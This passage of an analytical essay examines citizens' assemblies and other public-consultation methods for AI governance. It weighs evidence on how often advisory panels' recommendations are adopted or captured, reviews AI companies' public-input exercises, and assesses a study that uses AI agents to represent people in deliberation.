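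An assembly of 100 people in proportion to the world's population would have about 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government might not accept its judgment on American companies. The assembly would need the Chinese government's cooperation to recruit and protect the Chinese members, and other governments would wonder whether those members could speak freely. An assembly without them would not reassure the Chinese government. These problems seem more serious than doubts about the members' competence, because the whole purpose of the proposal is to be credible to every side.

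Landemore herself has raised the objection that a global assembly may be too slow. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she writes that a worldwide, in-person process leading to one would be right if there were a few years to spare, "but we may not have that much time". Snohomish County took eleven months from its council's decision to a final vote, with one language and 29 members, while the American review of a new model lasts at most 30 days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using assemblies before a crisis to set limits on officials' emergency actions, and afterwards to judge whether those actions were legitimate. This seems the best use of them, but somebody would have to convene the first one before the emergency.

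Elected politicians can work faster. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from four AI companies, the institute, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its report five weeks later.

The assembly could not fine a company or shut down a data centre. In a stag hunt it would not need to, because every company would want to keep pacing as long as it believed the others were. If evaluators caught one company racing, the others would stop pacing, and the fear of that would deter cheating. This works only if evaluators catch the cheat before it builds a decisive lead. Governments would probably have to support the arrangement with a treaty. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention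 on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.

### What the citizens' track has obtained

A more modest campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, wants citizen deliberation to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI. It proposes doing this through local "community assemblies" and a global process. The UN's expert panel also reports to the Dialogue. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and organisations that run citizens' assemblies. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is its interim secretariat.

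The campaign has so far gained an audience and some partners, but there is no sign that governments have given it a formal place in the talks or promised to respond to what citizens recommend. It launched a white paper and held events in Geneva in July 2026, then submitted recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it was running workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies.

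Campaigners have had similar hopes before. In early 2024 Landemore wrote that plans were under way to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at the Summit of the Future that September, and called it perhaps the best chance yet to build a lasting part of AI governance. At the summit, governments committed to creating the panel of experts.

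## How often advice is adopted and how often it is captured: studies of many cases

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often advice matters, because most became famous for what happened afterwards. Supporters of the Danish consensus conferences point to laws that followed roughly three of them, but the Danish Board of Technology had held 22 by 2002. The polygraph review was one of about 750 documents from the Office of Technology Assessment. Dramatic failures, such as Amsterdam's welfare software, also attract writers, but hardly anyone writes about a council that receives its panel's report and does not act on it.

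Selective publication can greatly distort how often panels appear to succeed. If ten of 100 panels changed a policy, and scholars wrote about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, then eight of the 17 published cases would be successes. Readers would conclude that panels succeed about half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

### What the databases can count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the largest collection of deliberative exercises. Its *Innovative public participation* reports 733 cases in 34 countries from 1979 to 2023. An earlier OECD review covered 282 cases in member countries, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026). The OECD also counts 41 arrangements that make deliberation a permanent part of government, up from 22 in 2020. It doesn't report what share of the 733 cases changed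 a policy.

Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway because of how the OECD chose its cases. Claudia Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, explains that impact was one of three criteria a case had to meet to be included. Because the OECD selected cases partly for their connection to decisions, the collection can't show how often that connection is missing. Chwalisz also notes that many authorities that held one exercise went on to hold others, which she takes as a sign that they valued the recommendations, though they may also have valued the publicity. In South Australia, according to *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*, some of the citizens' juries' recommendations became law, and the approach also helped the state's premier, Jay Weatherill, politically.

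A newer collection on AI has the same limitation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects in which affected people had a documented way to influence an AI system. It leaves out projects without one, so it can't be used to estimate how common such arrangements are. Mushkani found the projects mainly through English and German sources, which may partly explain why they are concentrated in a few countries.

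Academic research has not produced an overall rate either. In *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) searched for studies of "minipublics", panels of ordinary people recruited by lottery or another method meant to produce a cross-section. Of 394 publications, 131 dealt with effects on policy. Most of these examined whether decisions matched the recommendations or whether anyone took notice of them, and many examined both. Only 16 examined whether the minipublic had changed the way a government makes policy. Jacquet and Van der Does calculate no adoption rate and write of the larger effects, "We simply do not know enough about it yet".

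Two of their Canadian examples show why counting adopted recommendations would mislead. A count would record a deliberative poll on energy as a success because policy matched what the participants had recommended, but a close study found that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the decision. It would record citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people as a failure because they led to no clear change in policy at the time. But when researchers interviewed officials a decade later, they found that the health department had learned from the juries to consult lay people and had written standard procedures for doing so.

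### The fate of 571 proposals in Spain

The best figures on what happens to citizens' proposals come from Spanish local government. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied participation exercises that towns in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. They grouped the exercises by town size and type, selected 39 at random from these groups, and took up to 20 proposals from each exercise. They used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to find out whether the town had acted on each proposal, and did not count promises to act.

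The towns carried out 36 percent of the 571 proposals in full. They altered or partly carried out about half of the rest and dropped the other half. Towns adopted all the sampled proposals from four of the 39 exercises and none from three, so most towns adopted only some of what was proposed.

The table gives Font and colleagues' estimates of the chance of full adoption or rejection for different kinds of proposal, after allowing for other differences.

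| Kind of proposal | Carried out in full | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Did not challenge existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| Politicians and officials both strongly in favour | 46% | 20% |
| One or both not strongly in favour | 17% | 50% |
| From a participatory budget, where residents allocate public money | 51% | 19% |
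| From another kind of exercise | 30% | 36% |

About 41 percent of the proposals challenged existing policy. Combined with the estimates in the table, this means that roughly one proposal in nine both challenged policy and was fully carried out. That figure is a better guide to influence than the 36 percent, because a town might have carried out an unchallenging proposal anyway. It still doesn't measure influence, because others may also have been pushing for some of the challenging proposals.

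The effect of official support is probably overstated. The researchers did their fieldwork in 2014, several years after most of the exercises, and officials may remember having favoured whatever they ended up doing. The effect of an exercise's quality may be overstated too. Each proposal had a 45 percent chance of full adoption if the exercise had facilitators, good information and outside consultants, and a 24 percent chance if it had none of these. Good organisation may persuade officials, but a town may also spend more on an exercise whose results it already means to use.

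Most of these exercises were budgets, strategic plans or advisory councils, so the figures may not apply to panels chosen by lottery. The figures do fit the Amsterdam case, where the city dropped age from its welfare software when the Participation Council objected but rejected the council's advice to stop the project.

### Thirty out of thirty-five

Suppose a panel gives a city 35 recommendations on its use of AI. The city already planned to carry out 20 of them, such as training staff and publishing a list of its systems. Ten are new but cheap. The other five would bind the city, for example by letting an outside auditor switch off a system or letting residents appeal to an independent body. The city adopts the first 30 and rejects the last five.

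The city adopted 30 of the panel's 35 recommendations and will probably publicize the 86 percent adoption rate. But it had already planned 20 of these measures, and the panel didn't change them, so at most ten adoptions are evidence of the panel's influence. The city adopted none of the five recommendations that would have limited what it could do.

A second city rejects the 30 recommendations and adopts the five. Its adoption rate is only 14 percent, but its residents gain far more control over the software. In a third city, the panel leaves out the recommendations it expects the city to reject, and the city adopts all 30 of the rest. Adoption rates go up when panels ask for less, so judging panels by them gives organisers a reason to discourage the demands that matter most.

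A more useful report would sort recommendations before the government replies, by whether officials had already planned them and whether they would restrict the government itself. Whether a recommendation would restrict the government is fairly easy to judge from its text, but checking whether officials had already planned it requires the city's plans and budgets from before the panel met.

### How often governments follow experts

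Nobody seems to keep a general database of expert committees and whether their advice was adopted. The closest comparison covers a single agency, the US Food and Drug Administration. In a 2019 article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the votes of the agency's advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The agency disagreed with the committees 22 percent of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases its decision was stricter than the committee's advice.

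The agency followed its experts 78 percent of the time, and Spanish towns fully followed their residents 36 percent of the time, but this doesn't mean that experts have twice the influence. The agency usually asks a committee a yes-or-no question about one product, and an adviser who tossed a coin would match its decision half the time. The committee and the agency's own staff also study the same trials, so they would often agree independently. Residents can propose anything from a new pavement to a new policy, so their proposals are much less likely to match what a town would have done anyway.

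The disagreements are more informative because they show that the agency was willing to overrule its advisers, usually by being more cautious than they were. No comparable series exists for committees that advise on whether a technology should be used at all, as Warnock's did. Those questions come up too rarely and differ too much for a percentage to mean much.

### Counting attempts at capture

Evidence on the capture of AI regulation has grown quickly, but it consists mostly of people's impressions and press reports. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, and most of the experts named agenda-setting and advocacy as channels of industry influence. In ten of the interviews, experts also mentioned academic capture, meaning influence over university research through funding, computing power and jobs. The team invited a politically and professionally varied group,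 but no one who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

Most of these experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, but they worried that it might. When asked what regulation should aim for, they gave 14 different answers, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. This makes capture hard to measure, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about which outcomes count as capture.

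The counts are also weak because the interviewer showed people a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so the answers partly reflect what was on the list. The descriptions are more useful than the counts. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more information than anyone else. A policy expert in Britain said that this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a technical one. An expert body could easily be steered in this way without any member taking money or changing sides.

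Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) attempted a larger count in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation, mainly in the United States, Britain and the EU. They found 249 instances, each of which was one mechanism that two readers agreed was present in one article. The total therefore doesn't show how many laws companies changed, and it may count the same event more than once if several articles described it.

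The choice of articles strongly affected the result. The researchers took 25 at random from 100 that they and other experts had collected while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the expert-collected articles and 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The "revolving door", in which officials move to companies or the reverse, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent respectively. The expert collection was bound to contain more capture, because its articles were chosen for showing it. The Reuters figures are the better guide, though they too include only what companies did in public or what reporters discovered.

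The two readers at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This method is reasonable for a new subject, but another pair of readers might well reach a different total.

The list is also very broad. A company that says a rule will slow innovation may be wrong, self-interested, or right. Birhane and colleagues count the argument as one of the narratives that justify capture, and officials who repeat it may count as "adopting industry framing". Carpenter and Moss would first ask whether policy had moved away from the public interest and whether the industry had caused the shift. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about effects on regulation, yet conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.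 A statement in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* similarly says that no causal relationship can be drawn between attempts at capture and people's loss of influence, then adds that one "certainly seems to hint at" the other.

The interviews and the articles are good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy often and in many ways, but neither study can measure how often they succeed. That requires comparing drafts and obtaining private lobbying papers, as in the dispute over the EU's code of practice, and even there the cause of the change remained uncertain. A useful next study would take a random sample of proposed AI rules, record what companies asked for, and compare the rules they opposed with the ones they ignored.

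### Input that agencies record and don't follow

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that American public agencies have become very good at documenting what communities say without being bound by it. They cite a 2023 survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects consulted people without giving them decision-making power.

Their explanation is that an agency has to show it consulted people, so it counts meetings, sorts comments into themes and files a report. A request for a clearer privacy notice fits those categories, but a demand not to use the system at all, or an account of what years of police surveillance have done to a neighbourhood, does not and tends to be left out. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". It can happen even when every official involved is sincere, so it doesn't require the deliberate action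 that Carpenter and Moss look for. It still moves the result toward the sponsor's interests.

They examined 22 documents from three cases:

- **Allegheny County, Pennsylvania**, uses software to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The trap operated through purchasing and design, before any consultation had begun.
- **Detroit** held a fully documented public process on Project Green Light, a police surveillance scheme, and changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised against the city's facial recognition for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted".
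- **Oakland, California**, has an ordinance that gives residents a legal role when the city buys surveillance technology. Participation had more effect there, but the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which its own supporters immediately saw as a way round it.

The comparison suggests that participation works better when participants have power that the agency did not give them and cannot withdraw. Pandey and Saxena trace the idea to Scandinavian design projects in which trade unions negotiated over new workplace technology. In Oakland, the law gives participants some of this power.

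Three cases picked for contrast can illustrate a theory but can't show how common the problem is. Pandey and Saxena also write that Oakland's partial escape does not count against their argument, because it shows where the trap moves to. An argument that treats both failure and success as support is hard to test. Amsterdam fits the argument poorly. The city's published record includes, in plain words, the Participation Council's demand that the city stop, so officials had no trouble understanding the objection. They were allowed to disagree with it, and they did.

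*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), however, cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate a minipublic through framing. This may be true during deliberation, when members have time to think, hear from several experts and talk with each other. These conditions offer less protection against a sponsor who picks a narrow question beforehand or ignores the answer.

### Companies that consult the public

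Some AI companies have held their own exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained a test model on the results, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. It reported that this model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. Anthropic did not adopt the public's rules as a whole, but in March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models.

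In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but did not promise to follow what the participants decided. It then set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025, it compared its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people from different countries. It accepted some of the changes this suggested and postponed or declined others.

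Meta has worked with the Stanford laboratory that helped run Taiwan's deliberation. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, about 1,500 people in four countries discussed chatbots in 2023, and Meta held another forum on AI in 2024. It published what participants thought but made no commitment to act on it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the results changed its products.

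The traceable influence is therefore small, consisting of one principle at Anthropic and some passages at OpenAI. The companies deserve credit for publishing enough to make even that visible. But each company chose the question and judged its own response, and the questions were about how a product should behave, not whether to release it. In the example of the 35 recommendations, the five that would bind the sponsor were never open for discussion.

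### AI agents as stand-ins

In November 2026 researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind proposed a way to consult far more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI system, the "policy writer", drafts the group's policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

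The team first ran 1,000 discussions among invented people, asking them for rules on large groups of AI agents. The participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. To get real disagreement, the team changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, one priority was limits on government surveillance.

The study measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to what that person wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their total is 20, so the two budgets are 80 percent alike. Over nearly 6,000 discussions, people got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents had more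 influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude, and less if they ran on Mistral's model.

Then 746 real people each tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and sending an agent came second. Its satisfaction rating was 68 percent of the way from the single system's rating to the rating for taking part, and its fairness rating was 82 percent of the way.

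These are good results for an inexpensive method, but the comparison favored the agents. Even the people who took part themselves were talking to machines, so the study doesn't show how the agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants also changed their views less when an agent spoke for them, which is a serious loss because people join a deliberation partly to learn things that might change their minds. It is also worrying that the invented people agreed so easily. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with opposing political positions drifted toward the underlying model's leanings as they argued. Such drift could produce a consensus that no group of people would have reached, and hide the value conflicts that a panel ought to expose.

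The sponsor would also gain new ways to affect the result, because whoever runs the system chooses the model, the order of speakers, the options and the policy writer. A company could use these choices to sway a discussion of its own products without anyone noticing. Participants who know how to instruct an agent would do better than those who don't. An independent body could fix some of these problems by running the system, giving every agent the same model and message length, and rotating the speaking order.

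One of the main uses the researchers suggest, consulting agents on decisions that depend on confidential information, has a problem that is harder to fix. The agent would have information that the citizen it represents may not have, so the citizen could not tell whether it had represented them well, just as a client could not judge a lawyer who was unable to discuss the evidence. The researchers recommend using the agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. The agents seem best suited to trying out questions before a panel meets, or showing a panel how a larger public might divide, with people still making the final recommendations.
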